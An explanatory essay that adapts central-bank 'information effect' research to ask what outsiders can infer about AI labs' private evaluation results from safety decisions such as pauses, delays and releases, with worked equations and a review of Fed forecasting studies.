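# What outsiders can infer about an AI lab's private test results from its safety decisions

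## Why a safety decision can reveal private test results

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, contained no test scores.

AI developers test their models in private before deciding what to do with them. Outsiders, such as rival labs, governments and people who forecast AI progress, usually see the decision first and the test results later, in part, or never. So when a company gives up revenue or research time on safety grounds, they infer that it probably saw something worrying in its tests. That is sometimes right, but the company may also have reacted to public news, followed a stricter policy than outsiders supposed, or had reasons unrelated to its tests. Economists have studied the same problem with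 central banks for decades. When a central bank surprises the public with an interest rate decision, it may be revealing its private forecast of the economy, or it may only appear to be. The economists' approach applies fairly well to AI, with some important differences.

### What developers test and what they decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of test. The first is automated evaluations, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each one it will treat as a sign of danger. It then checks the results with "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Both kinds of test use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because OpenAI wants to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. Ordinary customers do not get that version, so outsiders cannot simply reproduce the company's numbers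 by testing the released product.

A developer's private evaluation results are what its own tests show about a model's abilities or behaviour, before or without publication. Occasionally a company publishes them, which leaves outsiders much less to infer. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably be better at hacking, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the scores behind the warning. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

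AI developers decide how to act on test results using a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and it sets two thresholds in each area, High and, above it, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. A model that reaches High needs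 safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

No score triggers any of this automatically. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, reads the test report, applies what the framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject.

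Some of the resulting decisions are much more visible than others. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a proposal for labs to stop work together when one of them finds dangerous capabilities, lists what a developer could pause: training, release, access to similar models already on the market, and publication of related research. Customers notice when a company restricts access or a launch date slips, but outsiders don't notice a pause in training unless the company mentions it, which it may do late. OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the pause had ended.

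Release is also a safety decision, and people tend to infer less from it than they could. The framework lets OpenAI release a High model with adequate safeguards, so a release shows that the company thought its safeguards were sufficient, but not that the model was harmless. Stronger safeguards are also ambiguous, because OpenAI starts work on them once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally determined that it has. Silence can mean that the tests found nothing, that the company has not finished them, or that it prefers not to discuss them.

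### The decision equation

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, write the choice of a central bank as a short equation. The interest rate equals a rule applied to the state of the economy, plus a random departure from the rule. For an AI developer the state of the world has a private part and a public part, so the equation becomes:

decision = rule(private results, public news) + other motives

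or, in symbols,

D = f(R, N) + M

To allow arithmetic, D expresses the decision as a number, such as the number of days a company delays a release. R is the private evaluation results, and N is public news. The rule f is how the company actually acts on what it knows, which may differ from its published framework. M is everything else that affects the decision.

Before the decision, outsiders have some expectation of it. They know N. They have to guess the results (call the guess R₀) and they have to guess the rule (call that guess g), so they expect g(R₀, N). If they have already allowed for the motives they know about, M is only the part they did not foresee. The surprise is the decision minus the expectation, and adding and subtracting f(R₀, N) splits it into pieces:

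surprise = [f(R, N) − f(R₀, N)] + [f(R₀, N) − g(R₀, N)] + M

The first bracket is the difference between what the company does given its real results and what it would have done if the results had been what outsiders guessed. Only this difference carries information about the tests. When outsiders learn from it, economists call this an information effect. The second bracket holds the results fixed and compares the company's real decision rule with the rule outsiders thought it used. It can be large even if the tests found nothing unexpected.

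Suppose outsiders expected a delay of ten days and the company delays by forty. They observe the thirty extra days and nothing else. All thirty could come from alarming results. All thirty could equally come from a company that is more cautious than anyone thought, or from a shortage of chips, or from some mixture, and a single decision does not contain enough information to tell these apart. (The neat addition is itself a simplification. Where a rule relies on holistic judgment, a company under commercial pressure may read the same ambiguous score more kindly, and then the motives have got inside the rule.)

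The economists' dispute depends on the bracket for a misjudged rule. Bauer and Swanson point out that influential earlier studies in effect assumed that the public knows the central bank's rule. If g equals f, the bracket is zero, and any surprise that is not a random departure must be private information. Without that assumption, the surprise could have another explanation, which Bauer and Swanson call the response to news. In that account, the bank and private forecasters read the same public data, but the bank reacts more strongly than people expected, so its decision only appears to reveal something it alone knew. Bauer and Swanson argue that this explains the evidence for the US central bank better than private information does.

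Outsiders probably know AI labs' rules less well than investors know a central bank's, because the labs' published rules leave a lot open. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards barely mention how much assurance OpenAI would require, and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment. A reader can know exactly where the Critical threshold lies without knowing how sure the company needs to be before it acts.

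The policies also change. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the commitment to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no rival is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for the case where every rival with such a model has strong safety measures. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever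 it thinks that appropriate.

The rewrite changes what outsiders can infer from both releases and delays. Under the 2025 text, a release implied that Anthropic considered the remaining risk acceptable. Under the 2026 text, Anthropic might release a riskier model because its rivals are going ahead too, so a release is weaker evidence of reassuring tests. A delay may now reflect what Anthropic believes about its rivals' models as much as what it found in its own. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many had relied on in making important decisions, which is a clear case of g differing from f. OpenAI's rule is changing too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its framework that August because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drafted in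 2023.

Cost is the most obvious of the other motives, and it usually discourages caution. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves consume. A lab with worrying results might put off a step like that, and its inaction would then hide the results. Limited computing capacity can have the opposite effect, since a company without enough chips to serve a new model has a reason to launch it late and little incentive to correct anyone who credits safety. Publicity is harder to judge. Announcing that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability, and OpenAI gave the Astra story to a news outlet first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. That doesn't prove anything about why the company slowed down, but outsiders should allow for the possibility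 that publicity played a part. Labs may also act to comply with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its safety practices align with requirements in California and the European Union. A step that a company takes because the law requires it for every large model reveals little about any particular one.

### From a surprise to a probability

The equation lists the possible explanations without weighing them. For that, outsiders need the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a decision is if the private results are alarming than if they are not:

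likelihood ratio = P(decision | alarming results) ÷ P(decision | results not alarming)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form. It works with odds, meaning the probability that the results are alarming divided by the probability that they are not:

odds after the decision = odds before the decision × likelihood ratio

If the odds were 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and the likelihood ratio is 3, the new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%.

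The bottom half of the ratio is the harder part to judge. People can easily imagine alarming results leading a company to pause, but they less often ask how likely the pause would have been without them. Every other possible reason for the pause, such as an unexpectedly strict rule, a legal duty or a shortage of chips, raises that probability and weakens the evidence. If a company takes the same precaution with every model, whatever the tests show, the ratio is 1 and the precaution gives outsiders no reason to change their minds about any one model's results. OpenAI came close to this in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

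A high cost, by contrast, raises the ratio. A company with harmless results is unlikely to make an expensive pause for show, so the bottom of the ratio shrinks. Economists call such an action a costly signal. People believe it because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. A press release about safety costs almost nothing, so its ratio should be close to 1 on its own.

Test results that are not alarming may be either inconclusive or reassuring. A company takes precautions because it cannot rule out a danger, even if it has not found one. It is therefore likely to take them after alarming results, fairly likely after inconclusive ones, and unlikely after clearly reassuring ones. This makes a precautionary decision good evidence that the results were not reassuring, but much weaker evidence that they were alarming.

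Both probabilities in the ratio should also be conditional on public news. Suppose everyone knows that a lab's model has just broken into another company's systems. The lab is then likely to pause whatever its unpublished tests show. If outsiders revise their view of the lab because of the break-in, then revise it again by the same amount because of the pause, they count the break-in twice.

### Where the central bank comparison holds

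The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fits the equation well. Before each meeting of its interest-rate committee, its research staff prepare economic projections that the public cannot see. The committee follows a rule that outsiders know only in part, and many people with money at stake study its decisions. Economists can test their theories on the Fed, but the same tests are hard to run on OpenAI or Anthropic for several reasons.

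The committee meets eight times a year, according to TIME's history of the Fed's briefing papers, and the dates are widely known. Investors bet on the outcome beforehand, so market prices reflect what they expect. Bauer and Swanson can therefore measure the surprise in an announcement as the change in short-term interest rates in a 30-minute window around it, and they can do so for nearly two decades of meetings. AI labs make major safety decisions rarely and at no fixed time, and the decisions are hard to compare. It isn't clear, for example, whether a two-week training pause is a bigger step than restricting access. No comparable market prices these decisions in advance, so outsiders have to estimate what the lab was likely to do before they can say how surprising its actual decision was, and reasonable people may disagree about that estimate.

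According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*, the Fed's staff forecasts become public after five years, by rule, so economists can check what the bank knew when it acted. Labs are often quicker but more selective. OpenAI published some of Astra's test results in *Path to Astra* (2026), 25 days after its first announcement. The company's framework provides for disclosure about "major deployments" and allows it to redact or summarise. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, also with redactions, though it discloses that each redaction exists. It has also committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. Still, outsiders will mostly get to check their guesses against models that a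 lab eventually released, and those may well have the less alarming results.

A lab's safety decision can reveal more than a Fed decision, even if outsiders have a harder time interpreting it. The Fed's staff study an economy that thousands of other people also measure, and a bank analyst can read the same employment report on the same morning. Nobody outside a lab can run its unreleased model unless the lab grants access. Rivals can guess at the model's abilities from their own models, and governments may get to test it early, but the gap between R and R₀ could easily be wider than any information advantage the Fed has over Wall Street.

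## Evidence that forecasters learn from central bank rate decisions

When the Federal Reserve set interest rates higher than expected, private forecasters in the United States on average raised their growth forecasts and lowered their unemployment forecasts. An unexpected rate rise should have the opposite effect on forecasts, because higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so households and companies spend less and the economy slows.

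Many economists use the information effect to explain why forecasters may expect stronger growth after the Fed raises rates. In this account, forecasters infer that the Fed knows the economy is stronger than they thought, and this good news outweighs the damage they expect from higher borrowing costs. A pause at an AI lab could similarly have opposing effects on outsiders' expectations, since it slows the lab down but may also suggest that its model is more capable than they had assumed.

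This explanation works only if the Fed knows something that forecasters don't, its rate decisions reveal some of that knowledge, and forecasters notice. Romer and Romer (1996) tested all three conditions in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, which appeared in a journal in 2000.

### The Fed's forecasts against private ones

Romer and Romer wanted to explain why interest rates on bonds of all maturities usually rose when the Fed tightened policy. Tightening should lower inflation in the long run, so rates on long-dated bonds should fall. One common explanation was that investors took the tightening as a sign that the Fed had bad news about inflation.

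To find out whether the Fed had any such news, Romer and Romer used the Greenbook, the document that contains the Fed staff's private forecasts. They compared Greenbook forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with three commercial ones: the Blue Chip survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms, the forecasts of a firm called Data Resources, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For each they estimated an equation of this form:

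commercial forecast error = a + b × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast)

The error is actual inflation minus the commercial forecaster's prediction. If b is zero, seeing the Greenbook would not have helped the forecaster. If b is one, then whenever the two forecasts differed, inflation was on average about what the Fed had predicted. In that case, if a commercial forecaster predicted 3% and the Fed predicted 4%, the best guess was 4%, and the commercial forecast added nothing.

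For horizons beyond the current quarter, b was typically between 1 and 1.5. The Fed also had useful private information about output, though those estimates varied more. This test suits the question better than comparing accuracy does, because a forecaster can be less accurate overall and still have information useful to others.

The Fed's advantage probably did not come from secret data. It sees official statistics at most a few days early, and its advantage persisted several quarters ahead, where a few days hardly matter. Even when Romer and Romer handicapped the Fed by using its forecast from the month before the commercial one, the result survived. They concluded that the Fed's staff were probably just better at interpreting information that everyone had, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than any commercial firm. (One exception is industrial production, which the Fed measures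 itself, and which may explain why it did so well on output in the current quarter.)

In the notation of the decision equation, the Greenbook shows R after a five-year delay, and the commercial forecast stands in for R₀, so Romer and Romer could check how well the Fed's decisions revealed the gap between them. They tracked the Fed's moves from 1974 to 1979 and 1984 to 1991, once using *Wall Street Journal* reports and once using the Fed's own interest rate target. When the Fed raised its target by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above the commercial forecasts. An outsider who saw the rise could therefore infer some of what the Greenbook contained, but the signal was weak. Nearly all the estimates were positive, though most were only marginally significant.

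Forecasters did seem to learn from the signal. After a one-point rate rise, they increased their inflation forecasts by about 0.15 points, a little over half of what the signal justified. Romer and Romer suggest two reasons for the shortfall. First, a rate rise also lowers inflation eventually, so forecasters should not adopt the Fed's earlier forecast in full. Second, to work out what a rate rise usually signals, firms would have had to study forecasts more than five years old, which few had reason to do. The response was almost always positive for Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but often negative for Data Resources.

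Romer and Romer saw that news arriving between two forecasts could influence both the Fed and the forecasters. They tried to remove this influence by controlling for the change in the Fed's forecast over the same period. That change is a reasonable but noisy proxy for the news, because the Fed's forecast also changes when its private view does.

The Fed may have lost much of its advantage since then. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001 and found that the Fed's forecasts were better only for inflation at very short horizons. The original result is also disputed. Romer and Romer left out October 1979 to December 1984, when the Fed under Paul Volcker brought inflation down sharply, and still got estimates of about one. But according to Bauer and Swanson, a 2004 paper by Faust, Swanson and Wright found that without the Volcker episode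 the Fed's inflation forecasts were no better than private ones. Romer and Romer's finding is best taken as evidence about the 1970s and 1980s.

### Surprises, forecasts and promises

Romer and Romer used all changes in the Fed's target, whether or not investors expected them. Later studies isolate the unexpected part of each change using futures, contracts whose prices depend on the interest rates investors expect in the coming months. If the Fed raises rates by as much as investors expected and says nothing new about its plans, these prices should hardly move.

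Futures prices also respond when the Fed leaves today's rate alone but hints at what it will do next year, which economists call forward guidance. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) separates surprises in the current rate from surprises in its expected path, and compares both with monthly changes in Blue Chip forecasts. Between February 1994 and June 2007, when an announcement led investors to expect higher rates, forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raised their inflation forecasts. No statistically significant response went in the direction that textbook theory predicts.

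Bauer and Swanson found small effects when they repeated the exercise. A surprise of one percentage point in the expected path of rates was associated with a fall of about 0.2 points in forecast unemployment, and a surprise in the current rate with a fall of about 0.1 points. Averaged over three quarters, neither estimate was quite statistically significant, though some of the estimates for individual quarters were. They found no significant effect on inflation forecasts.

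Campbell and colleagues are probably better known for distinguishing two kinds of guidance. In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, a central bank says how it expects the economy to develop and what it will probably do as a result. In Odyssean guidance, it commits itself to a policy that it will later be tempted to abandon. The name refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens.

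In January 2012 the Fed said that it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least "late 2014", which could be read as a promise or a forecast. If it was a promise to keep rates low even after the economy had recovered, it was good news for growth, because people could count on cheap borrowing during the recovery. If it was a forecast, the Fed expected the economy to still be weak almost three years later, and a sensible listener would have become more pessimistic. Outsiders face a similar problem when an AI developer says it will hold a model back for six months. The developer may be predicting how long its safeguards will take to build, which would be evidence about the model, or it may be promising to wait regardless of its test results.

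Campbell and colleagues concluded from the direction of the forecast changes that the Fed's surprises had a substantial Delphic component. They reasoned that if the Fed and the public were equally well informed about the economy, a surprise could reveal only what the Fed wanted to do, and forecasts should have moved in the textbook direction. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the public had misjudged the Fed's rule for setting rates.

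### Thirty minutes around an announcement

The best-known evidence for the information effect comes from Nakamura and Steinsson's *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised until its journal publication in 2018). To measure the surprise in each Fed announcement, they tracked five interest rates from 10 minutes before it to 20 minutes after, ranging from the Fed's own rate just after the meeting to the three-month rate that investors expected a year later. They combined the changes into one number, scaled so that a one-point surprise raises the yield on a one-year government bond by one percentage point.

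The window is short because the Fed rarely acts without a reason, and the reason usually affects the economy too. For example, interest rates fell sharply in September 2001 because the Fed was responding to the terrorist attacks, but a statistical model that uses monthly data can wrongly count that fall as an independent change of policy. Ten minutes before a scheduled announcement, prices already reflect all the public news. Very little else is likely to happen in the next half-hour, so any jump in rates should come from the announcement.

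Nakamura and Steinsson checked this by comparing announcement windows with similar windows on days without an announcement, which show how much rates move anyway. Correcting for this background movement barely changed their estimates of how bond markets respond when they used 30-minute windows, but it made a large difference with one-day windows, where three of the six estimates they compared changed sign. The 30-minute window therefore seems to measure the surprise cleanly.

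To see how forecasters responded, Nakamura and Steinsson then compared the change in the Blue Chip survey's average growth forecast from one month to the next with the surprise in between. The survey collects predictions in the first few days of each month, so they dropped announcements from the first week, because forecasters might have answered either before or after them. They also left out unscheduled meetings and the worst of the financial crisis, from July 2008 to June 2009. That left 120 observations between 1995 and 2014.

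They fitted a straight line:

change in growth forecast = constant + slope × surprise

Nakamura and Steinsson estimated a slope of 1.01, with a standard error of 0.32, whereas standard theory predicts a negative slope. Bauer and Swanson estimated 0.92 from the same sample, so a surprise of one percentage point went with an increase of about 0.9 points in forecast growth. All the surprises were far smaller than that, typically about 0.05 points, which implies that forecasters raised their growth forecasts by about the same amount. The surprises accounted for only 6% of the variation in the forecast changes, so forecasters were mostly responding to other things. In the same sample, Bauer and Swanson found no significant effect on unemployment forecasts, where Campbell and colleagues had found one.

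Nakamura and Steinsson acknowledge a weakness in their design. They measure the surprise over half an hour but the change in forecasts over a month. The slope shows what forecasters learned from the Fed only if the surprise is unrelated to everything else that changed their forecasts that month, and the narrow window can't guarantee this. Bauer and Swanson's objection that the Fed and the forecasters were both responding to public news starts from this weakness.

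Nakamura and Steinsson have some separate evidence from the Greenbook. If the Fed's private view drives its surprises, rates should be higher than people expected mostly when the Fed is more optimistic than they are. The surprises did tend to be positive when the Greenbook predicted faster growth than Blue Chip did, and the gap between the two forecasts tended to narrow afterwards.

Like Romer and Romer, they think the Fed's advantage lies mainly in analysis. To show that analysis of public facts can move markets, they cite Kenneth Bruce, a Merrill Lynch analyst who downgraded the mortgage lender Countrywide on 15 August 2007. Countrywide's shares fell 13% that day.

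Nakamura and Steinsson built a model of the economy in which an announcement can change people's beliefs about the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate at which policy neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. In the model, this information effect accounts for about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates, and only a third is a real tightening. But they chose the model's settings partly to reproduce the rise in growth forecasts, so the two-thirds estimate is only as reliable as the survey result.

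They also point out that most of what the Fed reveals about the economy would have come out anyway in later statistics, so the announcement matters because people learn it sooner.

### Separating information from policy

A Fed announcement can contain both news about the economy and a change of policy, and the interest rate shows only their combined effect. Jarociński and Karadi (2018), in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises*, separated the two by also looking at share prices. A pure tightening of policy should lower share prices, because investors discount future dividends more heavily and expect companies to earn less. Good news about the economy should raise both share prices and interest rates. So if share prices and interest rates move in opposite directions after an announcement, the policy change probably dominated, and if they move together, the economic news probably did.

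Their example is 20 March 2001. By their account, the Fed cut its rate by half a point, more than markets expected, which should have lifted shares. Instead, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell within half an hour. The Fed's statement had warned of "substantial risks that demand and production could remain soft", and investors apparently cared more about the warning than about the cut.

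Jarociński and Karadi studied 240 announcements between 1990 and 2016, and in about a third of them shares and interest rates moved together. For the European Central Bank, the proportion was almost half. Shares are volatile, so some of these cases could be chance, but chance alone would not explain why the economy developed differently after the two kinds of announcement. Output and prices fell after rate rises that came with falling shares, and companies had to pay more to borrow compared with the government. When shares rose with rates, output and prices rose and credit became easier. This is stronger evidence than a change in forecasts because it concerns what happened to the economy. Bauer and Swanson accept that these information shocks had the reported effects, but note that there were few significant shocks.

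Zhu (2021), in *Let the Market Speak*, objects that the directions in which two prices move are consistent with a range of answers about how much of a surprise was information. Zhu's own method uses only interest rates. When the government publishes statistics on jobs, prices or output, the short-term rate that investors expect about a year ahead moves most, and the rates they expect sooner or later than that move less. This pattern was nearly the same for all nine types of statistics that Zhu examined. Zhu then treats a Fed announcement as the sum of a data release and a policy change. The part of the movement in rates that fits the data-release pattern counts as information, and a second pattern, unrelated to the first, counts as policy.

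Zhu applied this to announcements from 1991 to 2019. Most of the detailed tests cover the years to 2008, and in those tests the information part accounted for the puzzling forecast changes. When it raised the rate expected three months ahead by one percentage point, forecasters increased their prediction of the next quarter's growth by about 0.9 percentage points. The policy part had little clear effect. The information part was also larger when the Greenbook was more optimistic about near-term growth than Blue Chip. This is reassuring because Zhu used neither forecast to construct the information part. Unlike a comparison with the Greenbook, the method doesn't require a five-year wait.

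But the result depends on which earlier news Zhu controls for. It gets a little stronger with controls for news that arrived between the Blue Chip survey and the announcement. The signs reverse when Zhu controls instead for market movements over the whole preceding quarter and a broad index of economic data. The information part therefore seems to reflect old news that forecasters already had. Zhu thinks the Fed understood this news better than they did, and shows that Greenbook forecasts of growth and unemployment tended to be more pessimistic than Blue Chip's after share prices fell. This is plausible, but it implies that the Fed's private information was more a matter of judgment than of facts.

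### Forecasts that a rate change cannot affect

All these studies must account for the fact that a rate decision changes the economy as well as revealing something about it. *The Current Month Fed Information Effect* (Friedrichs and Miller, 2024), a note by two Federal Reserve economists, avoids this problem by studying forecasts of inflation that has already happened. The inflation figure that the government publishes in May describes prices in April, so a rate decision in May can't change it. If forecasters revise their prediction of that figure after the decision, and no other news explains the revision, they must have learned something from the Fed.

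AI test results are like the April prices because a lab's decision to pause cannot change the results of tests it has already run. Outsiders who revise their guess about those results therefore don't have to allow for any effect of the pause.

Friedrichs and Miller used individual forecasts that Bloomberg collected between 2010 and 2020 and dated to the day. They compared forecasts from just before a Fed meeting with forecasts from just after it, controlling for other statistics published in between and for movements in share and bond prices. A monthly survey does not allow such close control. After a surprise of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), forecasters raised their predictions of monthly inflation by about one basis point on three of the four measures and by about five on the fourth, the headline consumer price index.

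The last figure is hard to believe. A surprise of five basis points, typical in Nakamura and Steinsson's data, would add a quarter of a percentage point to a single month's predicted inflation, which is more than prices rose in most months of that decade. The estimate is also unstable, rising from below one and statistically indistinguishable from zero without the controls to between about five and seven with them. The estimates for the PCE index, a broader measure of consumer prices, stay close to one whatever the controls and are more credible. Even so, each estimate's hundreds of forecasts come from only 14 to 21 monthly releases, each paired with one Fed meeting, so a few unusual meetings could have strongly influenced the results.

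## Evidence that central banks and forecasters react to the same public news

In September 2007, as the US economy was weakening, the Fed cut interest rates by more than investors expected, and private forecasters lowered their predictions of growth. They may have taken the large cut as a sign that the Fed knew something bad that they didn't. Or they may have been reacting to the bad news that prompted the cut, in which case they would have lowered their forecasts even if they hadn't heard about the cut.

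This is the response to news, and Bauer and Swanson tested whether it could replace the information effect as an explanation.

### Between the survey and the announcement

Forecasters answer the Blue Chip survey at the start of each month, and the Fed makes its announcements on the 17th, on average. In between, the government usually publishes its jobs report, and figures on prices and retail sales follow in the second week. Share and commodity prices move every day. By the time forecasters answer the next survey, they have seen all of this as well as the Fed's decision.

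Suppose a strong jobs report leads forecasters to raise their growth forecasts and the Fed to raise rates by more than investors expected. Anyone who compares only the rate surprise with the change in forecasts will see the two rise together and may conclude that one caused the other. Statisticians call the jobs report an omitted variable because it affects both and the comparison leaves it out.

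Bauer and Swanson highlighted eight of the announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result. In March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008, the surprise was towards lower rates, forecasters became more pessimistic, and the economy was clearly weakening. In May 1999, November 1999, June 2003 and January 2004, the surprise was towards higher rates, forecasters became more optimistic, and the economy was strengthening. June 2003 is the least clear case, because unemployment was still high and the Fed cut rates that month, though by less than investors expected.

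### Controlling for the news

Eight suggestive dates don't prove much, so Bauer and Swanson tested the idea on 217 announcements from January 1990 to June 2019. They measured news about jobs, growth and inflation as the difference between the published figure and what market participants had expected a few days earlier. They also used a broad index of economic activity, and changes over the previous 13 weeks in share prices, commodity prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

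This news explained 40% of the variation in changes to growth forecasts and 64% of the variation in changes to unemployment forecasts. It also explained 12% to 20% of the variation in the Fed's surprises, depending on the measure of surprise. For example, a 10% rise in share prices predicted that the Fed would set policy about 1.5 basis points tighter than investors expected, which is a small difference, though most surprises are also small.

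Bauer and Swanson then put the news and the surprise into the same equation:

change in forecast = constant + slope × surprise + effects of the news

The slope shows how forecasts change with a surprise of one percentage point when the news is the same.

| Forecast | Slope without news | Slope with news | Variation explained without news | Variation explained with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.325 | −0.588 | 1% | 42% |
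| Unemployment | −0.391 | 0.328 | 2% | 65% |
| Inflation | 0.288 | −0.035 | 2% | 31% |

Without the news in the regression, the slope for growth was 0.325, which is not statistically different from zero and already much weaker than the estimate from Nakamura and Steinsson's shorter sample. With the news included, the slope became −0.588 and statistically significant, so forecasters lowered their growth forecasts after an unexpected tightening, as textbook theory predicts. The slope for unemployment also changed sign.

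The increase in explained variation, from 1% to 42%, comes almost entirely from the news, which explains 40% on its own. The Fed's surprises add about two percentage points. Forecasters learn far more from everything else that happens in the month than from a rate decision.

### Why investors kept being surprised

It is odd that old news could predict the Fed's surprises at all. Investors had seen the news before the Fed acted, and market prices should have reflected it. Bauer and Swanson's explanation is that investors underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond. They illustrate this with a small model in which the Fed has no private information about the economy. Everyone observes x, the state of the economy relative to normal, and the Fed sets the interest rate i according to a rule:

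i = a × x + e

Here a is the strength of the Fed's response and e is a random departure from the rule. The public doesn't know a and has to use an estimate, â. The surprise is therefore:

surprise = (a − â) × x + e

This is a version of the decision equation without any private results. Suppose a is 0.5, investors think it is 0.3, and x falls to −2. Investors expect the Fed to cut rates by 0.6 points, but it cuts them by 1 point. The Fed knew nothing about the economy that investors didn't, yet the extra 0.4 points look like a sign of hidden bad news.

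Afterwards, investors revise their estimate of the rule. They can't see e, so they attribute only a share of the surprise, w, to having misjudged a:

new estimate = â + w × (surprise ÷ x)

w = x²σₐ² ÷ (x²σₐ² + σₑ²)

The term σₐ² measures how unsure investors are about the rule, and σₑ² measures the typical size of the random departures from it. If w is one-half, investors raise their estimate from 0.3 to 0.4. Because w increases with x², people learn most about the rule when the public news is dramatic. The same should be true of AI labs. If a lab pauses just after a major public incident, outsiders can learn a lot about how it responds to incidents, even if they learn nothing about its tests.

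In the model, investors would eventually work out a, because it never changes. But according to Bauer and Swanson, the real Fed became more responsive to economic news over about three decades, so investors were learning a rule that kept changing.

### What forecasters say they do

In July 2019, Bauer and Swanson also emailed questions to the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. Many said they rarely revise their forecasts after Fed announcements, because Fed officials usually signal the outcome in speeches beforehand. The table shows how many firms would change their growth forecasts, and in which direction, if the Fed announced tighter policy than they expected.

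| Growth forecast after a tight surprise | In the interest rate | In the written statement | In officials' rate projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Lower | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Depends on other factors | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the forecasters said they would raise their growth forecast, although the information effect predicts that they would. A few said it depended, and one of them would ask, "Does the Fed know something?"

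Four times a year the Fed also publishes its officials' forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation in the Summary of Economic Projections. Forecasters who believed that the Fed understood the economy better than they did would presumably pay attention to these. Of the 34 forecasters who answered a question about the projections, 24 said they don't revise their growth forecasts in response. Four move towards the Fed's growth forecast if it differs substantially from their own. Three use the projections to help predict interest rates, with the usual effect on growth, and one does the same but says the effect on growth depends on other factors. The last two said their revision depends on several things.

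These answers deserve some scepticism. Forecasting firms sell their own judgment, and their chief economists may not like to admit that they borrow from the Fed. Bauer and Swanson promised confidentiality, which removes the commercial motive, but they acknowledge that overconfidence could remain. People may also not know what influences them. There is some evidence from behaviour, though. Macroeconomic Advisers, a firm that has twice won Blue Chip's award for the best forecaster, updates its growth estimates almost daily. Bauer and Swanson found no case since 2002 in which it had changed them because of a Fed announcement. (The estimates cover only the current and next quarter, when a change of policy has had little time to affect growth.)

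### Whether the Fed knows more

The information effect is easiest to believe if the Fed forecasts better than other forecasters, as Romer and Romer found for the 1970s and 1980s. Bauer and Swanson compared the Fed's Greenbook forecasts with Blue Chip's from 1990 to 2013. Over the current quarter and the next three, the typical error for unemployment was 0.42 percentage points for both. For growth it was 1.64 points for the Fed and 1.60 for Blue Chip, and for inflation 1.13 for the Fed and 1.05 for Blue Chip. The Fed was clearly more accurate only for current-quarter inflation.

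Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, help reconcile these results with Romer and Romer's. They compared the same two sets of forecasts from 1984 to 2015, but looked at successive periods instead of averaging over all the years. The Fed used to have useful extra information about growth and inflation, at least for the near future, but later lost this advantage. The Greenbook also stopped predicting the Fed's surprises in the later years. Some of the turning points coincided with changes in how the Fed communicated, so one possible reason is that the Fed began telling the public more of what it knew.

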